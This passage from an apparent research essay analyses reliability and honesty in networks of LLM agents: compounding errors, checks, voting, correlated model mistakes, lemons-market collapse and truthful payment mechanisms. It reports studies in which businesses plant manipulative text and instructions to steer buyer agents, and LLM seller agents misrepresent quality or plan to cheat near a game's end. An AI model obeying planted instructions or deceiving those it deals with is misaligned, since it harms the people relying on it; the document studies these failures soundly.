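Three agents that are each right 85% of the time together produce a correct answer about 61% of the time (0.85³). Five agents that are each right 55% of the time do so about 5% of the time. One bad choice can cause most of the failures. Three agents that are each right 95% of the time produce a correct answer 86% of the time, but replacing one of them with the summarizer, which is right 60% of the time, cuts this to 54%.

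Reliability at a single hop (one hand-over of work) varies widely. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) measured how often the first agent in a chain introduced an error, and found rates from under 1% to about 40%, depending on the model and the task. Chains without clear roles and checks were less accurate than a competent model working alone.

The product can be too pessimistic because it doesn't account for repair. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) points out that a later agent may reject or revise a misleading input instead of adopting it. In Singh and Pawar's unchecked runs, about 61% of the planted figures reached the final report, and later agents dropped or corrected most of the others.

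A caller can also add a check at each hop. An agent's result is wrong with probability 1 − r. If the check catches a share v of wrong results and somebody then corrects them, an error gets through with probability (1 − r)(1 − v), so the hop's reliability becomes:

r′ = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − v)

With r = 0.92 and v = 0.5, r′ is 0.96. Five such hops give 0.96⁵, or about 82%, compared with 66% without the checks.

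The formula for r′ assumes that somebody corrects the bad summaries that are caught. If the caller instead sends rejected work back to the same agent until something passes, and each attempt is independent, the reliability of what passes is r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − v)). Retrying is a worse substitute for correction when the agent is weak. For r = 0.92 the reliability is still about 0.96, but for r = 0.55 it is 0.71, compared with 0.78 from the formula for r′.

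Failures in a chain are unlikely to be fully independent, since a badly drafted contract could confuse every agent. Mittal therefore also gives a bound based on Boole's inequality, which states that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. If each of five hops fails 4% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is at most 20%, so the chain is right at least 80% of the time however the failures are related. The bound is useful only when hops are fairly reliable. If five agents are each right 55% of the time, their chances of failure add up to 225%, and since no probability can exceed 100%, the bound gives no information.

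Shared weaknesses can even help a chain. If three agents are each right 85% of the time and all fail on the same contracts, the chain fails only on those contracts and is also right 85% of the time, compared with 61% if their failures were independent.

### Checks at each hand-off

Singh and Pawar also compared a chain with no checks, a chain with one check at the end, and a chain with a check after each hand-off. The results from Singh and Pawar strongly favor checking early:

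| Result | No check | Check at the end | Check at each hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the end check, which could detect errors but not get them corrected, so it was bound to leave about as many in the report as no check at all. A final reviewer who could send the report back might have done much better. The checks also compared figures with reference data, and a planner has no such data for a legal summary.

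Consistency fell mainly because corrections got lost. In about a third of the cases where a check caught a false figure, the next agent left out the false figure but didn't include the correct one, leaving a gap in the report.

The checks at the three hand-offs caught 75%, 52% and 11% of the planted figures. If their misses had been independent, together they would have caught about 89%. They caught 77%, only two percentage points more than the first check alone. Repeating the same kind of check adds little if the same errors get past it each time.

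Many checks are also superficial. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 records of multi-agent systems at work. Missing or incomplete checks made up 8.2% of the failures they labeled, and incorrect checks accounted for another 9.1%. In one case, a chess program passed review because its code compiled, although nobody had tested whether it followed the rules of chess. When the researchers added a check against the task's overall goal, one system's success rate improved by 15.6%.

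In law, too, an answer's relevance is a poor test of whether it is correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) scored 11,055 written answers from 15 models and found a correlation of just 0.08 between relevance to the question and correctness, where 0 means no relationship. A planner that accepts a summary because it discusses the right clause therefore has very little evidence that the summary is correct.

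### Can several agents outvote a bad one?

A caller that can't check a summary could ask several agents for one and accept the majority's answer. If three agents are each right 85% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But if each is right only 55% of the time, the majority is right about 57% of the time, and below 50% the majority does worse than a single agent.

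The theory of Byzantine faults also covers agents that tell different things to different members of a group. Lamport, Shostak and Pease described the problem in 1982. The classical result is that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them are faulty.

A group of three agents can't tolerate even one faulty member. Suppose A tells B that the supplier pays, and C tells B that A said the customer pays. B can't tell whether A told B and C different things or C is misreporting what A said. If a fourth agent, D, also reports what it heard from A, B can go with the majority of the three messages.

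This procedure gets the working agents to agree, but if all four misread the clause in the same way, they will agree on the wrong party.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) objects, as Mittal does, that the classical approach assumes independent failures. The theorem itself assumes only that no more than f members fail, even if those members conspire, but people usually expect that limit to hold because they assume failures are independent. A group of seven agents can tolerate two faults. If each agent is wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, more than two are wrong about 7% of the time, and larger groups would exceed their limit less often. If the agents always err together, the group exceeds its limit 15% of the time, whatever its size.

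Language models can sometimes beat the classical limit. On school-level math problems, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that groups could still reach consensus when six of seven agents were malicious, probably because an agent can work through a math problem itself and reject a bad argument. This is much harder with an ambiguous clause. Another approach gives more weight to high-confidence answers. However, *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) notes that one such scheme relies on agents to report their confidence honestly, so the caller must still trust what agents claim about themselves.

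### Models tend to make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers that different models gave to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing randomly among the wrong options would have produced 33%. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

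Choosing models from different companies only slightly reduces shared errors. With accuracy and other factors held constant, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also had more similar errors. One model from Google and one from Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

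The pattern looks stronger in law. On 305 questions about Colombian law, each with three wrong options, Manrique and colleagues found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best model was right on 90.5% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 models was right on only 84.3%. Weak voters don't explain this result, because 15 independent voters with the models' average accuracy of about 75% would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting provided no way to identify which one.

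Agreement between agents is even weaker evidence on a question such as "who covers the losses, the supplier or the customer?", because there is only one wrong answer, so two agents that are both wrong will agree. Suppose two agents are each right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 97% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, that falls to 90%.

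A standard formula converts a group with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent voters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In an example from *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 among small models making rough numerical estimates, so 30 estimates from different models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

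Adding agents to a voting panel can't make up for a weakness they all share. Suppose 90% of contracts are ordinary and each agent reads them correctly 91% of the time, while the other 10% are confusingly drafted and each agent reads them correctly only 31% of the time. A single agent is right on 85% of contracts overall. A very large panel would get nearly all the ordinary ones right and nearly all the confusing ones wrong, so its accuracy would be about 90%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as the panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases on which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right.

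Having a model judge the summary has the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrates weaker models because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

Discussion doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that increasing a debating team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Letting agents look up evidence helped much more, cutting the failure rate on two sets of questions from 75% to 36%.

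The planner already has the contract, so it could check the summary by requiring the summarizer to quote the sentence that names the party who pays. A simple program could confirm that the sentence appears in the contract, and a lawyer could read it in a few seconds, but someone would still have to notice if another clause changed its meaning.

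## What happens to a network in which every claim is free?

One bad summary ruins one job for the planner. But if callers across a network can't tell good summarizers from bad ones, providers may also lose their incentive to do good work. George Akerlof described this problem in a 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*, named after the American slang for bad cars.

The owner of a used car knows how well it runs, but a buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. The owners of the best cars won't sell for that little, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls. Buyers then offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

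The market can disappear completely, as in this made-up example. Suppose owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $10,000, with every value equally common, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. Every car should change hands, because a sale could benefit both sides. But at a price of $8,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $8,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $4,000 to their owners on average, and so $6,000 to buyers, who won't pay $8,000. At a price of $6,000, the average car on offer is worth only $4,500 to buyers. The same happens at every price, so nobody sells a car.

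Mittal argues that a network of agents works in the same way, with capability claims in place of sellers' assurances about their cars.

### Why free claims can't separate providers

Mittal's model has two types of provider. The better type, a share λ of all providers, gives a correct result with probability r_H, and the weaker type does so with probability r_L. Each provider knows its own type, but callers see only the claims. A provider's reward B(ρ) rises with ρ, the reliability that callers think it has, because callers send more work, or pay higher fees, to providers they think are more reliable. Claims are cheap talk, meaning they are free to make and callers can't verify them.

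When every claim is free, no pattern of claims that distinguishes the types of provider can last. If callers expected higher reliability from a card offering "expert summaries" than from one offering "basic summaries", every provider with the "basic" card would switch to the "expert" wording to collect a larger reward. Callers could then learn nothing from the "expert" wording. The same argument works for any two claims.

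Callers then have to judge every provider at the average:

ρ = λ r_H + (1 − λ) r_L

With Mittal's values of r_L = 0.55 and r_H = 0.92, and providers split evenly between the two types (λ = 0.5), the average is 0.735. Callers underrate the better type by 18.5 percentage points and overrate the weaker type by the same amount.

The proof assumes that callers correctly judge how little a claim is worth. In the experiments on tool descriptions, language models often favored unsupported boasts. If weaker providers boast more, a network of such callers could get correct results less than 73.5% of the time.

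### Why providers stop investing or leave

Reliability usually costs money, for example for a stronger model or more careful testing. Suppose a provider can become the better type by spending 10 cents per task, and that its reward in dollars equals its perceived reliability. If callers judge every provider at the average of 0.735, each earns 73.5 cents per task. Because callers can't see the improvement, a provider that invests keeps only 63.5 cents, 10 cents less than one that doesn't. So no provider invests, λ falls to zero, and every provider ends up earning 55 cents.

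All the providers would have done better if they had all invested, since each would have earned 92 cents and kept 82 after spending 10. But no provider can bring this about alone. In a network of 100 providers, one provider's investment raises the average by only 0.37 percentage points. Even if callers noticed, that provider would gain less than half a cent per task for the 10 cents it spent.

Good providers may also leave. Suppose the better type could earn 70 cents per task elsewhere, perhaps by selling summaries to law firms under contract. When λ = 0.5, it stays because it earns 73.5 cents in the network. If λ fell to 0.3, average reliability would be 0.661, so the better type would earn only 66.1 cents and would leave. Callers would then expect a reliability of 0.55 from the remaining providers. With many levels of reliability instead of two, each departure lowers the average and can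 trigger the next, as with the cars.

These two results differ in strength. Good providers leave only if they have a better offer elsewhere, so under Mittal's analysis some networks can keep them. The investment result doesn't depend on such an offer, but it assumes that providers benefit from being reliable only through their reputation with callers in the network. That assumption may not hold for a company that built a summarizer for its own lawyers, since it has already paid to make the tool reliable and may list it for strangers at little extra cost.

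Mittal also simulated the collapse. Each provider had its own cost of investing, and in each round it chose the option with the highest payoff given the state of the market. Half the providers had invested at the start, but within a few rounds hardly any were still investing, and the reliability that callers received had fallen to 0.55, averaged over 24 runs with different random seeds. Reliability stayed near 0.92 in a second version, in which faking a test cost providers more than they could gain by overclaiming.

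Mittal warns that the simulation illustrates the model and doesn't measure any real system. The program never queries a language model, and Mittal chose the reliabilities. The collapse also follows from the rules, because a provider that picks the better-paying option will never pay for something that doesn't affect its reward. The 24 runs show that the program behaves as the proof describes, but they couldn't have contradicted the proof.

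### When free claims become informative

The collapse relies on three assumptions: callers learn nothing from results, providers lose nothing by failing, and every provider wants every task.

A caller that can check results doesn't have to treat a provider as average for long. With Mittal's numbers, it starts with an estimate of 0.735. One correct summary raises this to 0.78, and five in a row raise it to 0.89, while a wrong summary at the start lowers it to 0.61. The caller can also hold a provider to its claim. Suppose it has ten contracts to summarize, one after another. It pays $1 per summary to a provider that claims to be an expert, but drops it after the first mistake. It pays 40 cents per summary to a provider that offers rough drafts, and puts up with mistakes. A provider can expect to earn these amounts in total:

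| Provider's reliability | If it claims to be an expert | If it offers rough drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | $7.07 | $4.00 |
| 0.55 | $2.22 | $4.00 |

Each type earns more by telling the truth, even though both claims are free. This holds only if the caller recognizes mistakes and sticks to its rule, and if a provider it drops cannot return under a new name.

In describing agent networks, Mittal assumes that callers and providers keep their identities and deal with each other repeatedly. But the proof of the collapse covers a single encounter, and Mittal adds memory to the model only as part of the proposed remedy. A caller can keep its own records without a new protocol, so Mittal's starting point is too pessimistic for work that callers can check.

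Mittal also gives a rough formula for what an overclaiming provider stands to lose in future business:

δ / (1 − δ) × p × g

Here g is the provider's gain per period from overclaiming, p is the chance per period that callers catch it, and δ is the value the provider places on a dollar next period compared with a dollar now. With δ = 0.9, the loss is 9pg, which exceeds g if p is above about 11%. For a contract summary that nobody checks, p could be far lower.

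A provider may also lose money directly when it fails. Suppose it earns 50 cents per summary, but each wrong one costs it $1.50 in refunds and complaints. The better type expects to gain 38 cents per task and the weaker type to lose about 18 cents. The weaker type would leave the skill off its card, so callers could learn something from even a one-bit claim. The same is true for any cost per wrong summary between about $1.11 and $6.25. Below that range both types list the skill, and above it neither does.

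Like the fines described earlier, this deters only a provider that knows it is weak. Some language-model sellers respond to losses. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), sellers dropped claims they couldn't support because of a penalty based on unreliable customer complaints, combined with a routine that made them reflect on their losses.

Mittal's types differ only in quality, so every provider wants callers to think it is the better type. But providers can also differ in what they are good at. Suppose one specializes in summarizing leases and another in summarizing software licenses. Callers pay each provider 50 cents per summary, and its computing costs are 10 cents in its own specialty and 30 cents in the other. If each has enough work in its own specialty to fill its day, listing the other would replace jobs that make a profit of 40 cents with jobs that make 20. Each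 therefore lists only its own specialty, and callers can believe the cards even if they never check a summary.

This probably helps less with software than with human lawyers, because a provider can often run more copies of an agent when demand rises. A provider with spare capacity would take even a 20-cent job, so both providers would list both skills.

Prices could also carry information, although an A2A card has no standard field for them. According to *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026), a price can show that an item is good only if it is high enough to deter sellers of worse items from copying it. Prices that high also prevent some worthwhile sales. In the simulated market for AI products in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), sellers of bad products charge the same as sellers of good ones, so buyers cannot judge quality by price.

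### Do language-model buyers believe false claims?

For *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which agents shopped for customers and other agents represented restaurants or building contractors. In one experiment, some businesses added false or manipulative text to their descriptions. They invented awards and customer reviews, spread fears about competitors, or planted instructions to choose them. The buyers' responses depended heavily on the model:

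| Buyer's model | Invented awards and reviews | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect with the strongest wording |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Often all payments to the manipulator |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Clearly more payments to the manipulator | Often all payments to the manipulator |
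| Qwen3-4B | Clearly more payments to the manipulator | Often all payments to the manipulator |

A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, completed too few purchases for a useful comparison.

The better results are encouraging, but the false claims were easy to notice. One restaurant advertised, in capital letters, more than 50,000 satisfied customers. A buyer that ignores such advertising could still believe a plain card that lists a skill the provider lacks.

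Buyers that resisted false claims still didn't compare offers carefully. Every model strongly favored the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. In some conditions, even Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time. A provider facing such buyers gains more from answering quickly than from doing better work, which could favor small, fast models over careful ones.

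When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents didn't learn from earlier purchases, so these experiments can't show how a market changes over time.

In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), twelve agents bought used cars from twelve sellers over 50 rounds. Buyers could see each seller's rating and the results of their own recent purchases. One dishonest agent ran several of the seller accounts and advertised poor cars as better ones. When an account's rating fell too low, the agent opened a new one with a good rating.

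Three dishonest accounts received less than 5% of sales revenue. Nine received only 10% to 17%, although they made up 75% of the sellers. The buyers were therefore far better than chance at avoiding false listings, although they didn't use the ratings consistently. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while those of the dishonest accounts fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 out of 1. Buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 fell for more of the false listings than those running on Gemini 3 Flash.

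Bids fell from about ten per round with three dishonest accounts to six per round with nine, as buyers passed on suspicious cars. This resembles the loss of trade in Akerlof's market, but some of the drop may reflect the smaller number of honest sellers. Karten and colleagues set that number, so the experiment doesn't test whether honest sellers would leave or start cheating.

### Do sellers cheat, and does trade stop?

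In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), Erlei and Meub studied expert services such as car repair, where a customer can't tell which treatment is necessary. Each market had four experts and four consumers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each consumer had either a big problem or a small one. A $6 treatment solved either problem, but a $2 treatment solved only the small one. Without further rules, an expert could use the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

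When the agents met only once, experts given no goal, or told to maximize their own payoff, always planned to cheat in this way, and no consumer hired them. Consumers also avoided experts told to care about fairness, even though those experts mostly planned to behave honestly. Trade therefore collapsed, for a slightly different reason than the one Akerlof gave. Standard theory predicted that experts would cut the higher price to $3, low enough to attract consumers who expected to be cheated, but the experts asked for $7 or $8 on average.

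A rule that obliged experts to solve the problem made their services worth buying, and every consumer took part. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) found the same with language-model consumers, although most experts still overcharged.

When the same agents met for 16 rounds, prices fell and almost all consumers were hiring experts by the fourth round. But experts told to maximize their own payoff still planned to give the cheap treatment for almost every big problem, and consumers kept coming back. Letting consumers recognize individual experts cut their total income from $160 to $55 when the experts were self-interested, about half of the $102 they would have received by staying out of the market. It raised their income from $103 to $184 when the experts had no stated goal. Callers may therefore fail to learn from results even when they could. Erlei and Meub found that these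 consumers paid more attention to low prices than to the experts' reasons to cheat.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), by Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, is a closer test of Mittal's investment result because sellers could choose the quality of their products. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, and the platform set the prices. A seller earned $4 from honestly selling a high-quality product, $1 from honestly selling a low-quality one, and $6 from passing off a low-quality product as high-quality. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and could rate the seller.

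Sellers earned the most from a single sale by cheating, but they misrepresented quality in only about 46 of 357 sales per run (13%). The number of low-quality products on sale was highest in the first round, at 48, then fell to between 10 and 13 per round. Quality thus improved, whereas it collapsed in Mittal's simulation. Ratings probably helped, since sellers often reasoned about how to repair their reputations. Honesty was still fragile, because when the researchers asked sellers about their plans, all of them said they intended to cheat near the end of the game, when bad ratings would no longer matter.

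Lei and colleagues also ran a version in which sellers could stake money on their claims and lose it if a buyer proved them false. Misrepresented sales fell to 14 out of 462 (3%). The rate also depended on the setup. When sellers could message one another, only 7 to 10 sales per run were dishonest even without stakes, although the researchers had put them under financial pressure.

*Diagon* (2026), by Liu, Shang and Jin, comes closer to the delegation that A2A supports. Twenty-five agents running on five models hired one another for real tasks, such as editing documents and analyzing data. They chose among bids based on price, past dealings and a written proposal, and had to decide how much to pay without knowing the work's true score. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest, so it could have selected for agents that overpromised. Liu and colleagues report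 that the agents still completed tasks worth more than they cost, although problems with payment persisted.

### Has a live network declined?

Mittal's work and these experiments are all theoretical or simulated, so they don't show whether any live agent network has declined as the model predicts.

Reliability may also rise in a market for lemons, because models keep improving and cheap agents can get better even if no provider spends more than it has to. If the cheapest summarizer improved from 0.55 to 0.80 while the best available one reached 0.97, callers would get better summaries than before but could still be in a market for lemons. The relevant measure is the gap between the reliability that providers could profitably offer if callers could recognize it and the reliability they actually offer.

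Researchers could look for that gap by giving the same tasks to a registry's providers and to the best agents available outside it, comparing their costs, and repeating the test over time. Neither the survey of public agent cards by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues nor Kraishan's study of the MCP registry did this.

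## Can the rules for awarding and paying for work make honesty the best policy?

In Mittal's market, providers overclaim because a bigger claim brings in more work and carries no penalty. A caller can change this incentive through how it awards and pays for tasks. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, is the study of rules under which self-interested participants do best by truthfully reporting what they know. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's book *Rules of Encounter* (1994) covers the division of tasks among self-interested software agents, and Nisan and Ronen's "Algorithmic Mechanism Design" (2001) covers scheduling.

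Theorists usually study direct mechanisms, in which each agent reports its private information once and a fixed rule determines who gets the work and who pays what. The revelation principle justifies this focus because, under standard assumptions, a direct mechanism in which agents report truthfully can achieve anything that a more complicated procedure, such as a long negotiation, can. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, traces the first version of the principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973. A researcher finds the best direct mechanism and then translates it into something more practical, since direct mechanisms aren't meant to describe real institutions.

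### An auction that rewards exaggeration

Suppose a correct contract summary is worth $100 to a caller and an incorrect one is worth nothing. Two providers want the job, and only they know their own figures:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct summary | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Cost of an attempt | $30 | $10 |
| Expected value to the caller | $90 | $60 |
| Expected surplus (value minus cost) | $60 | $50 |

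The caller should choose A, because A produces the larger surplus. If both agents were certain to succeed, a second-price auction would correctly select B. The lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid, so B would bid $10 and receive $30. B's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives, so B has no reason to misstate its cost.

If this auction asks for reliability as well as cost, an agent can profit by overstating its reliability. Suppose the agent with the highest reported surplus wins, and the caller pays it the value it claims to deliver minus the surplus its rival reported. If both are honest, A wins, receives $90 − $50 = $40 and gains $10 after costs. But if B claims a reliability of 0.99, its reported surplus is $89, so it wins, receives $99 − $60 = $39 and gains $29. The caller then keeps $21 on average instead of $50.

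B's own claim raises its payment, which the second-price auction avoided. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) points out that agents facing such a rule do best to claim they are certain to succeed. If A and B both do so, the auction compares only their costs, and B wins.

A fixed fee for success doesn't solve the problem either. If B earned $50 for a correct summary and nothing for a wrong one, it would expect to gain $20 from the job (0.6 × $50 − $10), so it would still claim whatever reliability gets it hired.

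### Paying for the result

Porter and colleagues replace the value the winner claimed with the value it actually delivers. The winner receives:

V × μ − S

Here V is the value of the task, μ is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, and S is the highest surplus reported by any other agent (or zero if there is no worthwhile alternative). If the winner's true chance of success is p and its cost is c, its expected gain is:

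(pV − c) − S

This formula does not include the winner's own claim, which affects only whether the agent wins. The agent benefits from winning only when its true surplus is higher than S, and an honest report makes it win in exactly those cases.

| | Payment based on the claim | Payment based on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest A wins and receives | $40 | $50 for success, −$50 for failure |
| A's expected gain | $10 | $10 |
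| B claims 0.99, wins and receives | $39 | $40 for success, −$60 for failure |
| B's expected gain | $29 | −$10 |
| Caller's average gain if A wins honestly | $50 | $50 |
| Caller's average gain if B wins by lying | $21 | $60 |

When payment depends on the result, the caller's gain is always S. If A succeeds, the caller pays $50 for a summary worth $100. If A fails, the caller has no usable summary but collects $50 from A. The winner therefore bears all the risk, and B's lie would cost B money and leave the caller $10 better off.

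Porter and colleagues prove that, under this rule, honesty is each agent's best policy whatever the others report, an honest agent and the caller can each expect at least to break even, and the work goes to the agents that produce the largest total surplus. The result also covers several tasks, provided that they don't depend on one another and that their values to the caller add up.

The proof assumes that agents know their own costs and chances of success, care only about their average earnings, and make a full effort. The last assumption matters less than it seems, because if A took the job and did nothing, it would save $30 but owe $50, whereas it expects to gain $10 by trying. Porter and colleagues say that many of their results also hold when agents can fail on purpose.

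### Who pays the fine, and who decides that the work failed?

An honest A fails one time in ten and then has to pay $50. The rule stops working if a provider has no assets to pay with. If B merely receives nothing when it fails, it expects to gain $14 (0.6 × $40 − $10) by claiming 0.99. This lie is unprofitable only if the caller can collect more than $35 from B when it fails. A deposit could secure the fine, but it would also exclude good providers with little cash. Porter and colleagues considered adding a fixed sum to every agent's payment, but rejected the idea because the payments would become unacceptably high. They write that they don't know how to minimize the risk that agents face.

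The caller also has to recognize bad work. If it catches a share v of wrong summaries and treats the rest as correct, B's expected gain from lying is $30 − $40v. Lying is therefore profitable unless the caller catches more than 75% of wrong summaries. The best check in Singh and Pawar's tests caught about that share with the help of reference figures. If nobody checks the summary, B gains $30, about the same as when payment doesn't depend on the result.

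The caller has a reason to lie too. If it declares a correct summary wrong, it collects $50 instead of paying $50, and it still has the summary. Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014), in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, reply that callers want good providers to stay in business, and a large undeserved fine could bankrupt one. That is plausible for companies that deal with each other regularly, but not for a planner that finds a provider in a registry and may never use it again. Someone other than the caller would then have to judge the work.

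### When one task is useless without another

In a contract review, a summary may be worth little without the list of risks that follows from it. In an example from Porter and colleagues, a caller values two completed tasks at 3 and either one alone at nothing. Two agents can each do one of the tasks at no cost and without fail. Because losing either agent would leave the caller with nothing, the rule credits each with the full value of 3, so the caller pays 6 for work worth 3.

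Porter and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee all four goals when one task's value depends on the others, even with just two agents and two tasks.

Tasks that have to happen in order cause a different problem. In another of their examples, an object has to travel over two links that belong to different agents. The second agent receives 18 if the object arrives and pays 2 if it doesn't. Suppose the first agent claims a 50% chance of success when its real chance is zero. The object never reaches the second agent, which owes 2 without having had a chance to carry it. The second agent would have done better to claim that it couldn't carry the object, so whether honesty is its best policy now depends on what other agents report.

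| Do tasks depend on one another? | Value to the caller | What a payment rule can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No | Adds up task by task | All four goals |
| No | Depends on the combination | All except that the caller breaks even |
| Yes | Adds up task by task | Not all four together |
| Yes | Depends on the combination | Honesty is best if the other agents are honest too, but the caller may lose money |

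Mittal's chain of agents belongs in the last row, because each agent works on another's output and the caller needs a correct final answer. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the kind of delegation where one false claim can do the most damage.

### Covering costs and adding a bonus

The caller can do better if it learns each agent's actual costs after the work is finished. Porter and colleagues adapt a method from Nisan and Ronen in which the caller reimburses those costs and adds a bonus linked to the surplus the job actually produced. In one version, the bonus is a small share of the difference between that surplus and the surplus expected from the other agents alone.

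With a share of 10%, A would receive $32 for a correct summary and $22 for a wrong one, and expect to gain $1. If B won by claiming 0.99, it would receive $13 or $3 and expect to lose $1. No agent in this example has to pay the caller, and the caller keeps $59 of the $60 surplus on average. The method also works when tasks depend on one another or are valuable only in combination, but honesty is then an agent's best policy only if the other agents are honest too.

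Verifying costs is the hard part, because A2A hides what happens inside a provider, and a company that runs its own model could charge itself an inflated price for using it. A cloud platform that hosts the agents might be able to work out at least their computing costs from its own records.

### Asking agents about one another

Providers may not know how reliable they are, or may define success differently from the caller. Ramchurn and colleagues give the example of a contractor that thinks its computer graphics are good enough for a feature film, while the film company disagrees. They therefore let every agent rate every other agent as well as itself. The caller combines the ratings into an estimate of each agent's chance of success, called trust.

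Ratings also give agents a new way to cheat. In one of their examples, a task is worth 1, neither agent has any costs, and the caller averages these ratings:

| | Rating of agent 1 | Rating of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From agent 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| From agent 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Agent 2 should get the job. But suppose the caller uses the rule from Porter and colleagues and ignores the winner's ratings when it calculates S. If agent 1 rates agent 2 at zero, agent 2's average drops to 0.3 and agent 1 wins. S is then 0.6, agent 2's rating of itself, so agent 1 expects to gain 0.1. It would have gained nothing by being honest.

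Ramchurn and colleagues solve this by paying the losers too. Each agent gets an amount that depends on whether the task succeeds, minus a fixed amount that its own ratings can't change. With a fixed amount of 0.6, each agent here receives 0.4 if the task succeeds and pays 0.6 if it fails. Agent 1 then expects 0.2 if agent 2 does the work but only 0.1 if it does the work itself, so it has a reason to let the better agent win. The drawback is that an agent has to pay a fine when another agent fails.

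The caller can also end up paying more than the work is worth. To attract agents with ratings as low as 0.3, the caller might have to reduce the fixed amount to 0.3. If both agents then turned out to have ratings of 0.8, the caller would expect to pay a total of 1.0 for work worth 0.8 on average. Ramchurn and colleagues offer a way to reduce such payments by making the fixed amount depend on the other agents' reports. A caller can also set the fixed amount higher and accept that weak agents will stay away.

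They prove that honesty is best whatever the others report, but only for agents that take one another's ratings at face value. An agent that doubts the ratings can be sure that honesty is best only if the others are honest. They also state that the caller can combine ratings in any way it likes. But Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015), in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, conclude that a similar kind of mechanism is truthful if and only if the method of combining ratings is multilinear, meaning that if all ratings but one stay fixed, the result changes in a straight line as that one changes. A weighted average has this property, but a rule that uses only the lowest rating doesn't.

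The time needed to find the best allocation grows exponentially with the number of tasks. With 20 callers and 15 providers, the worst case took Ramchurn and colleagues 34 seconds for 5 tasks, 40 minutes for 8 and three days for 10. Faster computers would shorten these times but wouldn't stop the exponential growth. A planner that needs one summary has a much easier problem than a marketplace that matches many callers at once.

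Other agents' ratings improve the estimate only if the raters know something useful, for example from having bought and checked the provider's summaries. An agent that has only read the card is guessing. Kaddour and colleagues found that models also tend to share one another's overconfidence, so an average of such guesses could be as overconfident as the provider.

### Hiding an agent

Under the rule that pays for results, neither A nor B gains by understating its reliability. If A claimed 0.75 instead of 0.9, its reported surplus would drop to $45, so B would get the job and A would lose its expected gain of $10.

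But suppose the same company owns both agents. If it enters only A, there is no rival, so S is zero. A receives $100 for a correct summary and pays nothing for a wrong one, which raises its expected gain from $10 to $60. The caller's gain drops from $50 to nothing. Separate owners could get the same result if A's owner paid B's owner to keep B out. The caller has little chance of noticing, because an agent kept out of the auction looks the same as one that doesn't exist.

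### Hidden skills and false names

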